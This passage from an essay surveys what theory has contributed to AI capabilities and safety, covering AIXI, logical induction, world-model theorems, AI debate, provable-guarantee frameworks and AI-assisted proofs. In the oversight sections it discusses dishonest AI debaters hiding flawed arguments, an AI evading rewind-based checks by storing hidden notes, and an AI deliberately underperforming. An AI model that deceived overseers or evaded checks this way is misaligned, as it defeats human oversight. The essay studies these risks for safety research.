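In at least one comparison, plain measurement did better. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted a formula to experiments on models with up to 3 billion parameters:

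learning rate = 38.5 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

By this formula, the best learning rate falls by about 14 per cent when the model doubles in size and 22 per cent when the data doubles. They trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using either this rate or settings transferred from a smaller model. At both sizes, the formula's rate gave clearly better exam scores. Separate learning rates for different parts of the network made almost no difference, which casts doubt on the main reason for the theoretical method.

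These were mixture-of-experts models, in which only some of the parameters process each token. The original theory did not cover them, so Zhou and colleagues may have found a weakness in later extensions rather than in the theory itself. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (2025) reports the opposite result, that separate settings for each part sped up training considerably and still worked in runs with about 600 times the computing power.

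### AIXI

Marcus Hutter started from intelligence in general rather than from any existing system. Around 2000 he asked what an agent with unlimited computing power would do if it knew nothing about its surroundings in advance. His answer was AIXI, the mathematical agent that Dewey considered in his assessment of MIRI.

At step k the agent takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. It tries to collect as much reward as possible by a final step m:

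aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every computer program q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards up to step m. ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

1. Treat every possible program as a theory of how the world works, and keep the ones that fit everything the agent has seen so far.
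2. Give shorter programs more weight. A program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much.
3. For each possible future, multiply the total reward by the weight of the programs that lead to it.
4. Choose the action with the highest weighted total, assuming that the agent will also choose as well as possible at every later step.

Suppose only two programs fit the agent's experience, one 20 bits long and the other 23. The shorter one gets eight times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the shorter program is correct, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right button gives nothing. If the longer program is correct, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives a reward of 10. The average reward is 8/9 for the left button and 10/9 for the right, so the agent presses the right button even though it will probably get nothing.

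No computer can carry out this calculation. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without giving an answer. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that do this, so the agent could never know that it had finished adding up the weights.

Hutter also defined a version called AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps. Each decision takes computing time of the order of t × 2^l. If l is 1,000 bits, the length of a 125-character text message, 2^l is a number with 302 digits. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, therefore lists AIXItl among agents that are extraordinarily intelligent but physically impossible to build.

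AIXI describes ideal behaviour but gives engineers hardly any predictions to check on a real machine. It has most clearly influenced how researchers define intelligence. In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, his former student and later a co-founder of DeepMind, defined intelligence as an agent's average success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Nguyen treats formal definitions like this as idealisations to study, not as foundations the field depends on.

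Some people have tried to turn AIXI into working software. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter, David Silver and colleagues replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors, and replaced exhaustive planning with random sampling. Their agent learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man. Silver later led the team behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. But AlphaGo and today's language models rely on neural networks, which nobody derived from AIXI. Dewey found that AIXI had inspired two accomplished researchers, and that still seems a fair summary of its practical effect.

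### Measured performance in place of understanding

Nguyen argues that engineers got so far with so little theory because they can train an AI system to improve the same score they use to judge it. If a test shows that a model is bad at arithmetic, they can train it to do better and test it again the next day. Doctors can't improve a drug that way, because each attempt would require another trial on patients.

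Theorists also have trouble keeping up because AI researchers create the systems they study. An astronomer can spend decades studying a planet's orbit without the planet being replaced. But each generation of AI models has new abilities and faults, and by the time someone has explained them, engineers may have moved on to the next.

Nguyen doesn't think practice has to run ahead of theory in AI. In symbolic AI, researchers could follow every step of a program's reasoning, but the programs failed outside narrow settings. Theory guided progress much more directly in the statistical methods that came before deep learning, partly because making a model larger often made it worse. Practice pulled ahead with deep learning, where larger models kept performing better, and a future method could change the balance again. Unless there is a theoretical breakthrough, he expects AI agents to widen the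 gap, because their long sequences of actions are harder to explain than a single answer.

Nguyen makes an exception for alignment, where he puts understanding ahead of measured performance. He cites the limits of benchmarks and points out that, as powerful models become cheaper, malicious people will be able to train them towards harmful goals as easily as others train them towards good ones, a problem that making one model behave well does not solve.

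His account of progress is most convincing for skills that engineers can score quickly and cheaply, and less so for slow judgements such as choosing a research direction. If those judgements are what separates today's systems from AGI, builders may need more theory than they have so far.

### Is a science of deep learning emerging?

Simon and thirteen co-authors argue that a proper theory is on its way. They call it "learning mechanics" because they expect it to resemble the parts of physics that describe motion. It would predict overall quantities, such as a network's error, rather than the value of every parameter. It would also aim to predict typical behaviour accurately rather than give guarantees for the worst case. Nguyen cites their work as a possible early stage of a real science.

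One example concerns the batch size, the number of training examples that a network processes before each adjustment. In 2017 engineers published a rule of thumb that doubling the batch size should mean doubling the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Theorists later derived this rule by treating training as a smooth movement with random jolts. In 2022 they argued that for adaptive training methods, which developers normally use for language models, the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs only twice the learning rate.

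Theory has also given a precise prediction of when training should become unstable. Suppose the error near its lowest point is shaped like a bowl, (s/2)w², where w is the distance from the bottom and s is the curvature. A training step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηs)w. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots so far that w grows, and training should become unstable. Experiments on networks that process all their data at every step found that the curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays close to it. Theorists have since explained that training survives there because the overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions. Engineers have not yet got much practical use out of this.

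Simon and colleagues admit that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They reply to sceptics partly by arguing that a partial theory can help before a complete one exists, as the width rules did. They also list ten open problems, such as predicting scaling exponents, and expect a theory of this kind to solve them within the next decade. That would be soon enough if AGI arrives when the LEAP panel expects, but much of that work would come too late if the Metaculus forecast is right.

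Ben Goertzel wants a more ambitious theory, one that could guide the design of AGI as precisely as aerodynamics guides the design of aircraft. He says nobody has produced it yet. Simon and colleagues want to explain the networks that engineers already build, whereas Goertzel starts from a general account of what a mind is and works towards a design. He has directed four software projects on this basis since 1997. By his account, their experiments aimed more at understanding AGI than at impressive results. None of the leading AI systems of 2026 was developed from these projects.

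He thought in 2021 that logic-based AI, another field with a lot of theory, might prove its value within five years by combining with neural networks. This has partly happened. AI systems now use software that checks mathematical proofs, but they still rely mainly on neural networks.

The comparison with aircraft suits LeCun's view better than Goertzel's. Before their first flight, the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of about 200 model wings. They used their tables of measurements much as AI companies use scaling laws. At the end of the First World War, Ludwig Prandtl published the theory that let engineers calculate the lift of a whole wing. Although it came after the first flight, aircraft designers used it for decades. Someone who expects AGI to be the equivalent of the first flight should not count on having a theory like Prandtl's beforehand.

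### When builders turn to theory

Builders have used theory mainly where trial and error became too expensive. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a company can usually afford to train its largest models only once, so it needs a way to choose their size in advance. The width rules met a similar need. Both kinds of result predict a number that engineers already cared about, and anyone can check them on small models before risking money on a large one. AIXI predicts no such number and can't be checked on small models.

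None of this work depended on AGI being near. When Kaplan and colleagues, Hoffmann and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues published their results, the combined forecast of published researchers for HLMI was still around 2060. The results proved useful within a year or two because companies were about to train larger models, and they would have been just as useful if AGI had been a century away. The work did require large neural networks to study, so a theorist in 1990 could not have measured the scaling laws of language models with billions of parameters.

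The width rules are also a small test of Soares's claim that theory takes a generation. Radford Neal analysed untrained, infinitely wide networks in the 1990s, and it took more than 25 years to get from there to a practical method. But for most of that time, nobody needed one. Once theorists began studying how such networks train, they had a flawed framework by 2018, a better one by 2021 and a practical method by 2022. That is much faster than Soares's examples from physics, though engineers could test these ideas in an afternoon, and ideas about controlling a superintelligent AI are much harder to test.

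Theory of this kind also goes out of date. The 2020 advice on model size lasted two years, and researchers had to extend the width rules to cover mixture-of-experts models. If AGI arrives in 2050, few of the constants that engineers measure today are likely to apply to it. This supports the worked example's assumption that theory about today's networks is more likely to apply if AGI arrives soon. It is unclear from the record whether theory about ideal agents also goes out of date, because builders have used so little of it.

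## What has theory contributed to making advanced AI safe?

AI developers turned to theory when it could predict a number they could check on a small model. Safety researchers rarely have such a number, because they worry mostly about systems that don't exist yet. Their theorems usually concern simplified models of AI, and the hard part is extending the results to a real AI. Four lines of work have made different amounts of progress on this: logical induction, a theorem about world models, debate between AIs, and AI with provable guarantees.

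### Logical induction

Someone who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give a 10 per cent chance that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the rules of arithmetic, and anything that follows from a certainty must itself be certain. An ideal reasoner would therefore already know every theorem, but a real AI has to guess at logical facts all the time, for example when it predicts what a program will do without running it.

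The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a partial solution. The paper was part of the MIRI research that Dewey assessed a year later.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. Every day a slow process, such as a program that searches for proofs, reveals a few more true statements, and traders bet against the reasoner's prices.

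Suppose the reasoner prices a statement at 40 cents and its opposite at 50. A trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents, and exactly one of them will pay a dollar, so the trader makes 10 cents without knowing what the statement means. If the reasoner keeps making this mistake, the trader's profits grow without limit.

A logical inductor is a reasoner against which no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Traders can use any strategy whose computing time on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

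Many sensible properties follow from this condition. If the reasoner kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 8 cents, a trader who bought a share every time would gain 2 cents per share on average, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner, designed their algorithm to have two of them, and proved that ten more followed.

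The hardest case is a statement about the market itself, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents the statement is true, so everyone buys, and at 60 cents it is false, so everyone sells. If traders can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they can profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, so between buying and selling there is a price at which the trader does neither. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and each day sets prices at which that trader has nothing to gain.

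This matters for safety because an AI that improves itself has to trust reasoning it hasn't done yet. Formal proof systems cannot fully establish their own reliability, but a logical inductor learns to trust its later beliefs more than its current ones. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes another possible use for logical inductors. A program called FairBot cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and two FairBots provably cooperate. When FairBot meets an unfamiliar program, it may not find a proof either way, but a logical inductor could give it a probability of cooperation to act on.

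The guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody can calculate how long that is. The algorithm is also extremely slow, and no one can direct it to a particular question, such as whether a given plan is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They hoped practical methods would follow, as happened with an earlier ideal method of prediction. No computer can run that earlier method, but many working statistical tools share its basic approach.

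*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the gap in the theory that would matter most to an engineer. The theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with a given amount of computing power can do, and gives no useful estimate of how much computing power a particular task requires. Unlike a scaling law, it therefore can't predict the result of an experiment.

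Programmers have written small versions of the algorithm to teach how it works. The nearest thing to a practical test uses a related idea. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) calculated how much a trader could earn by betting against a language model's forecasts. In 58 per cent of the pairs they took from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini gave an event and its opposite probabilities that were mismatched at least as badly as 50 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other.

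Using the same betting calculation to correct a model's forecasts made them more consistent but not reliably more accurate. The method draws on older betting arguments and on prediction markets, so it is weak evidence that logical induction itself has been useful. Theoretical work has continued with *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and Demski, 2023), which extended this kind of reasoning from beliefs to decisions.

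### The world-model theorem

An AI with good goals can still be dangerous if its beliefs are wrong. Levine's example is a delivery drone whose map marks a motorway as the customer's address. People need a way to check an AI's beliefs, but many AI systems have no explicit model of the world to inspect. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour didn't require one.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that sufficiently general agents must have learned one anyway. Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states. When it takes action a in state s, the world moves to state s′ with probability P. People give it goals made up of as many as n steps that it must complete in order. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Anyone who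 can watch such an agent choose can then work out an estimate of each P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that it cannot achieve together. For example, if a lever sometimes opens a door, the agent can aim for the door to open more than 30 times in 100 pulls, or for it to open 30 times or fewer. If it chooses "more than 30", the door probably opens on more than about 30 per cent of pulls. The questioner finds the probability by moving the dividing line until the agent changes its choice.

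If P is 50 per cent, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points of P. The error bound shrinks as the number of steps grows, so agents that can carry out longer plans must know more about the world. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not know these probabilities, and Richens and colleagues proved that its choices reveal nothing about them.

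The bound is much less helpful for rare events, the kind safety engineers worry about. If an action causes an explosion once in 1,000 times, the same agent's choices determine that chance only to within 0.47 percentage points, so the estimate could be zero or more than five times the true value. An estimate within 10% of the true value would require an agent competent at goals with about 220,000 steps.

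Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This is encouraging, though the test world was far simpler than the real one.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that act partly at random and can't see everything around them. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) has a version for agents that are competent only on average, and applies the idea to language models.

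Another result limits how far people can rely on the method. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), if the agent isn't competent at the goals in the real world, one can construct a different world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who sees only the agent's choices might then recover the wrong world. So people need independent evidence that the agent succeeds before they trust the extracted model. An AI that deliberately performed badly would also break the assumption of competence.

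### Debate

Developers usually train AI partly on human judgements of its answers, but people can't judge work they don't understand. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed letting two AIs argue for different answers in front of a person or a weaker AI. They hoped that judging a debate would be easier than finding the answer.

A calculation illustrates why this might work. Suppose one AI claims that a million-step calculation ends in 7, and the other disagrees. The first AI states the result at the halfway point, and the second points to the half that contains a mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after about 20 rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check by hand.

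Irving and his colleagues proved that, with ideal debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any question that a computer can answer using a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer takes. This is a much larger set of questions than the judge could answer alone. The proof assumes that one debater argues for the truth and that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious weakness they had found in the method while running debates between people. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake without knowing where the mistake is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to point to the faulty step, because finding it could take exponentially longer than writing the argument.

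Theorists have been trying to fix this since. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits both debaters to a realistic amount of computing. The judge then needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the calculation, but people must in principle be able to check the full argument step by step.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules instead. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and claim it is too high or too low. A prover that can't locate its own mistake has no good way to choose.

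This excludes some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent claims all being true. If the estimator gives each claim a 99 per cent chance, the conclusion has only a 37 per cent chance, but if it gives each 99.9 per cent, the conclusion has a 90 per cent chance. A long mathematical proof also depends on many claims all being true, and the protocol can't reliably handle an argument that is so sensitive to small changes in the estimates.

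The assumption that one AI is honest is awkward, because people most need oversight when they don't know whether to trust any of their AIs. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the answer to the question would stay the same even if a small share of the individual judgements behind it were wrong.

Suppose that share is 1 per cent, and that an AI reaches its answer from a million small judgements. If the answer is false, more than 10,000 of the judgements must be wrong. A checker who picks 300 at random has a less than 5 per cent chance of missing all the wrong ones, and doesn't need a second AI to help.

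The AI might still tailor its replies to the earlier questions. To prevent this, the checker saves a copy of the AI's state and restores it before every question, so the AI can't remember the earlier ones. People can't do this to a human witness. The protection fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset, which is a concern for AI agents that can use files and the internet.

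Guan and colleagues checked calculations that used up to 67 million judgements by a simple program that recognises handwritten digits. The checker typically needed about 76 of them. That number is enough, at the very low error rate they chose, only if a false answer would require roughly 30 per cent of the judgements to be wrong. Many important questions don't meet this condition. For example, whether a company broke the law may depend on one sentence in hundreds of pages of records.

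Debate has gone further towards real systems than the other three lines of work. Irving and his colleagues tested it on images of handwritten digits in their original paper. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about passages that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88 per cent correctly, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. But the researchers always told one debater to defend the correct answer, so the trial didn't test what happens when neither debater is honest.

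### Provable guarantees

David Dalrymple and his colleagues want AI systems to come with a guarantee like the ones engineers give for a bridge. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three parts that such a system needs:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states exactly what must or must not happen
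- a verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model and produces a proof or a numerical bound on the risk.

For an AI that controls a chemical plant, the specification might be that the pressure in a tank stays below a certain limit, and the world model would describe the pipes, valves and reactions. The verifier might then show that the AI has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of exceeding the limit.

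This proves something about the model of the plant. If the engineers left out a corroded valve, the proof is still correct and the tank may still burst. The chance of an accident is at most

(chance of an accident if the model is right) + (chance that the model is wrong)

If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, the overall guarantee is only that the risk of failure is below about 1 per cent, even though the proof gives a limit of one in a million. Lowering the overall figure requires a better model rather than a better proof.

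The main objection to the programme is therefore that the real world is too hard to describe. Richens and colleagues think that AI may improve faster than people's ability to model complex environments, and note that AI can already make good predictions in fields where scientists have no adequate model. Yu (2026) reviewed 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concluded that even an accurate world model does not guarantee safety, because mistakes in the AI's memory, planning or actions can still lead to harm.

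Writing the specification is just as difficult. Levine imagines an AI that proves inequalities for mathematicians and produces a correct, machine-checked proof of a statement slightly weaker than the one the mathematician wanted. Specifying "don't harm anyone" for an AI that runs a company will be much harder, because people can't write down what that means as exactly as they can in mathematics.

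Dalrymple and his colleagues accept that no one can model everything. They say the model needs only enough detail for the specification and setting in question, and should overstate possible dangers where it can. This makes the approach most promising for narrow tasks. In 2017, before they proposed their framework, researchers at Stanford had proved several properties of small neural networks from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 units, and the proofs covered the networks' recommendations but not the accuracy of the aircraft's sensors.

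For more general AI, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models in a form that a verifier can analyse, and correct those models as they go. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a model from the AI itself. This model would become more accurate as the AI became more capable, but their bound on its error is weakest for rare events, which a guarantee has to cover.

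### Theory without feedback

Critics of agent foundations object that mathematicians can prove many theorems without ever learning that they chose the wrong thing to study. Altair (2025) prompted a long argument about this in *Agent foundations* by admitting that it was hard even to think how experiments would be relevant.

One commenter replied that for every simple mathematical model that captures a real system, there are a million similar ones that don't, and only testing them against reality shows which is which. The commenter thought a proof adds to the danger of relying on a wrong model, because it makes people feel certain about a model they have no other reason to trust. The commenter also saw no reason to expect a theory of agents to work for the first very powerful AI if it cannot explain people or today's AI.

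Altair gave several reasons to study agents through theory. Experiments on powerful agents would be dangerous, and such agents don't exist yet. Researchers already have a lifetime's experience of agents, so they lack understanding more than data. Agency may also be like computation, which is the same whether it happens in silicon or with pencil and paper. Theorists worked out much of quantum computing before anyone could build the machines, as Turing had done for ordinary computers.

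Altair added in the discussion that the aim is a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. More than three years of work had not yet produced one, and Altair thought it might take a few more years.

The disagreement is mainly about what agents are like. If they are like computation, a few people with the right definitions could make a lot of progress without experiments. If they are more like economies or ecosystems, there may be no compact theory, and researchers will have to observe them case by case. One reader sympathetic to Altair thought this was still an open question. It seems hard to settle without comparing some theory with real agents.

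The critics have at least one good example. In 1970 two researchers published the "good regulator theorem", which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. The proof was sound, but as Richens and colleagues point out, it shows much less. Under the theorem's assumptions, the best controller always does the same thing in the same state, but that description also fits a controller that does the same thing in every state and so uses no information about the system.

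Agent foundations has also produced some ideas that people can test. One commenter predicted that language models would, without any special training, be fairly good at an idealised prediction task from the theory behind AIXI, and reported that they were. The commenter called the connection very loose, but the example shows that a theorist can check an idea about ideal reasoners on an ordinary chatbot, which was much harder when Garrabrant and colleagues wrote their paper.

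Theorists can also be useful without predicting numbers. *How theory can help AI safety* gives the example of programmers who avoid methods whose running time grows with the cube of the input's size, without calculating the exact time. Debate theory already offers some such guidance by showing which kinds of debate a dishonest AI could win, but people found the method's worst flaw by trying it.

### Were the useful ideas mathematical?

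In 2023 David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, argued that it was premature to think AGI was too close for mathematical safety research to matter, a view Yudkowsky had recently expressed. Timelines are uncertain, and theory has more time to help if AGI is far off. If AGI comes soon, regulation and human supervision might keep it in check for a decade or two, but controlling a much more capable superintelligence would still require a deeper understanding. Manheim added that money for work on language models was no longer scarce, and that many mathematicians would not be equally good at engineering, so moving them to that work would gain little.

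Manheim also argued that practical researchers were already investigating problems that foundational researchers had identified years earlier. When readers asked for examples, he said that researchers study the inside of neural networks partly because earlier writers worried that an AI might deceive people. He also pointed to research on AI systems that learn the wrong goal in training, a problem he traced to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

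His critics replied that neither idea had come from mathematics. They said people had described both in ordinary language, and nobody had needed a theorem to start looking for deception. Manheim answered that they were defining mathematics too narrowly. He said they could call the work "foundational conceptual research" if they preferred, since agent foundations was much the same thing.

The critics are right about rigorous theory, because Manheim's examples are evidence for what Nguyen calls conceptual rigour. A clear idea can spread quickly. An engineer who understands Goodhart's law can look for cases of it right away, whereas someone who wants to use a theorem has to show that its assumptions hold for a real network. So Manheim's examples are a reason to fund careful thinking about AI, but they don't show that proofs about ideal agents will be useful. His argument about superintelligence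 is stronger and doesn't depend on these examples.

### How long did it take?

The time from a first statement to a first test has been short for ideas that people can try on something small:

| Line of work | First statement | First test or use |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | 2016, for a problem known since 1950 | Small teaching programs, with no clear practical use after ten years |
| World-model theorem | 2025 | The same paper, in a world with 20 states |
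| Debate | 2018 | The same paper, on images of digits; language models by 2024 |
| Provable guarantees | 2024 as a general framework | Proofs about small aircraft networks in 2017 |

None of these tests amounts to a safeguard on a general AI system that the public uses. Debate is eight years old and logical induction ten, and neither has yet become such a safeguard. Provable guarantees have a longer history in narrow software, but nobody knows how to write the world model that a guarantee for a general assistant would need.

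Debate best shows how theoretical work progresses over time. Its theorists published the original proof in 2018, learned of the weakness in 2020, and proposed repairs in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Each repair responded to a problem in earlier work, so a larger team in 2018 could not have done all of it at once. These serial steps took one to three years each, much less than the 25 years in Soares's illustration. Small groups did the work, and more people might have shortened some of the steps.

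A new line of research that started at the end of 2026 and moved at the same pace as debate would reach debate's current stage at the end of 2034. That is a year later than the seven-year project in the worked example, so its chance of being ready before AGI would be slightly lower, at about one in three on the Metaculus dates and just under 90 per cent on the LEAP dates. Researchers have a better chance of being ready in time if they continue an existing line such as debate, which has had eight years of work and can now be tested on working language models.

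## Can AI systems do the theory themselves?

Researchers took eight years to bring debate theory to its present state. The claim that there is no time left for theory if AGI is near assumes that people will keep doing the work at about that speed. The argument for handing theory off to AI systems is that, if they become good researchers by the time AGI arrives, they might finish what people could not in time.

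### The handoff argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". He pointed out that the value of a discovery lies only in having the knowledge earlier than we otherwise would. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, so a proof in 2025 would have given us the result only a year earlier. Bostrom suggested leaving many of the eternal questions to more capable successors, so that people could concentrate on making sure those successors turn out well.

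On this view, theorists should work only on what people need before they can trust AI systems to do research. Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) defended a much wider range of work. He argued that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda is useful, because people can give it to later AI systems to work on. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters. He also argued that the better people understand the subject, the better they can direct an AI, so he recommended making as much partial progress as possible in the years or months that remain.

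Nesov thought this mattered most for agent foundations and decision theory, which might take people decades to make practical. Work on controlling today's language models may be useful soon anyway. His argument would apply even if AGI were certain to arrive soon.

### Objections to the handoff

Nikola Jurkovic replied that somebody has to decide what the AI systems research. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, their AI workforce probably won't pursue it, and the earlier human effort will have achieved nothing. Jurkovic advised theorists to win wide agreement about how their work would help, to build a reputation that might get them hired to supervise AI systems doing research, and to put off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy.

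John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, thought company leaders would matter much less, because no company keeps a lead for long, and if even one sells access to its best models, outsiders can use them for whatever they like. He thought theorists should learn to use AI researchers well. Lucas Teixeira answered that once AI could do research, companies would keep most of their computing power for themselves. Thane Ruthenis added that a company might stop selling a model that was too useful for cyberattacks, and that a ninety-day lead could become enormous if progress sped up.

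OpenAI and Anthropic produced their best-known proofs with unreleased models, which outsiders in 2026 have mostly had to wait for or make special arrangements to use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in October, in *Podcast about the Topic*, that OpenAI might release its model to paying customers within a couple of months. The company Physical Superintelligence got to use an unreleased Anthropic model. On the third day its system proved a conjecture about quantum computers that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2008, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). Waiting a few months matters little to a theorist at present, but it would matter a great deal if AGI were a few months away.

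Another reader, Charbel-Raphaël, guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. Deep theory takes time away from governance and from work on the safety of existing systems. Agent foundations might also be the wrong approach, and an AI that took up a mistaken agenda could entrench the mistake. Charbel-Raphaël suspected that theorists liked Nesov's argument partly because it justified work they already wanted to do.

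The factor of ten is a guess, but it is a smaller drop than in the worked example, which did not include a handoff. In that example, the value of a twenty-year project on ideal agents fell from 20 if AGI is far off to about 1 if it is near.

The most serious objection, raised by a reader called Kajus, is that the plan works only if the future AI is trying to help. Another reader, Haiku, thought that it would not be, that safety research could not keep up with research on making AI more capable, and that governance was the better hope. If people already knew how to build an AI they could trust with alignment research, they would have solved much of the problem they wanted to hand over.

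People need to trust an AI system less when they can check its work, and mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check.

### How people checked a proof that nobody understood

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum is finite when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that if ζ(s) = 0, then either s is a negative even number or its real part is exactly ½. If he was right, the number of primes up to any point stays close to a known estimate.

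Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the problem with the company's model Claude for about six weeks. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his account of the work. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to try it, and that Claude was ahead after that.

Their proof is based on an older one, for a version of the hypothesis that has polynomials in place of whole numbers. The older proof depends on how many times a function vanishes at a point, which mathematicians find by differentiating it. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so Alpöge and Claude used a chain of operations called theta lifts instead. Claude worked out that the chain should have about √X steps for a sum up to X.

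On 20 November Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step of an argument follows from earlier ones. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. By the next day, Lean specialists had done four things:

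1. They compiled all 175,187 files.
2. They used two independent tools to confirm that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, states it.
3. They confirmed that the proof used no extra assumptions.
4. They ran several proof checkers, written by different people, on an exported copy of the proof.

The exported copy was inert, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect the result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have been proved never to accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

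None of this required anyone to trust Claude or follow its reasoning. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof. The checks would have been just as good if a hostile AI had written it. This is a strong but limited answer to Kajus and Haiku.

It goes as far as the second check, which compared the theorem with a statement people already had. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and mathematicians had agreed for generations on what it means. In Levine's example, an AI fails this check by proving a slightly weaker inequality than the mathematician wanted.

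### An unfinished programme that AI completed

The closest thing so far to the handoff Nesov described comes from physics. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but nobody had proved that its quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban developed techniques for proving this but did not complete a proof. An unreleased OpenAI model built on those techniques and finished its proof on 9 September 2026. A Lean version followed on 16 October.

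Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof is 1,147 pages in ordinary language and about a million lines in Lean. Five outside physicists mainly checked whether the Lean statement matched the problem. They accepted the result on 10 November, though they said they did not fully understand the proof.

They had a harder job than the people who checked the Riemann proof, because "existence" can mean several things in physics. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) complained that OpenAI's announcement did not define the word. Its author first suspected that the proof covered only a small, finite region of space, then noted a commenter's point that OpenAI appeared to mean all of space, as the official prize problem requires.

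Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, said that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He believed that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. So the forty-year delay came from a lack of people who could do the work, and very little of it was serial research time. The same may be true of some of the 25-year problems in Soares's illustration.

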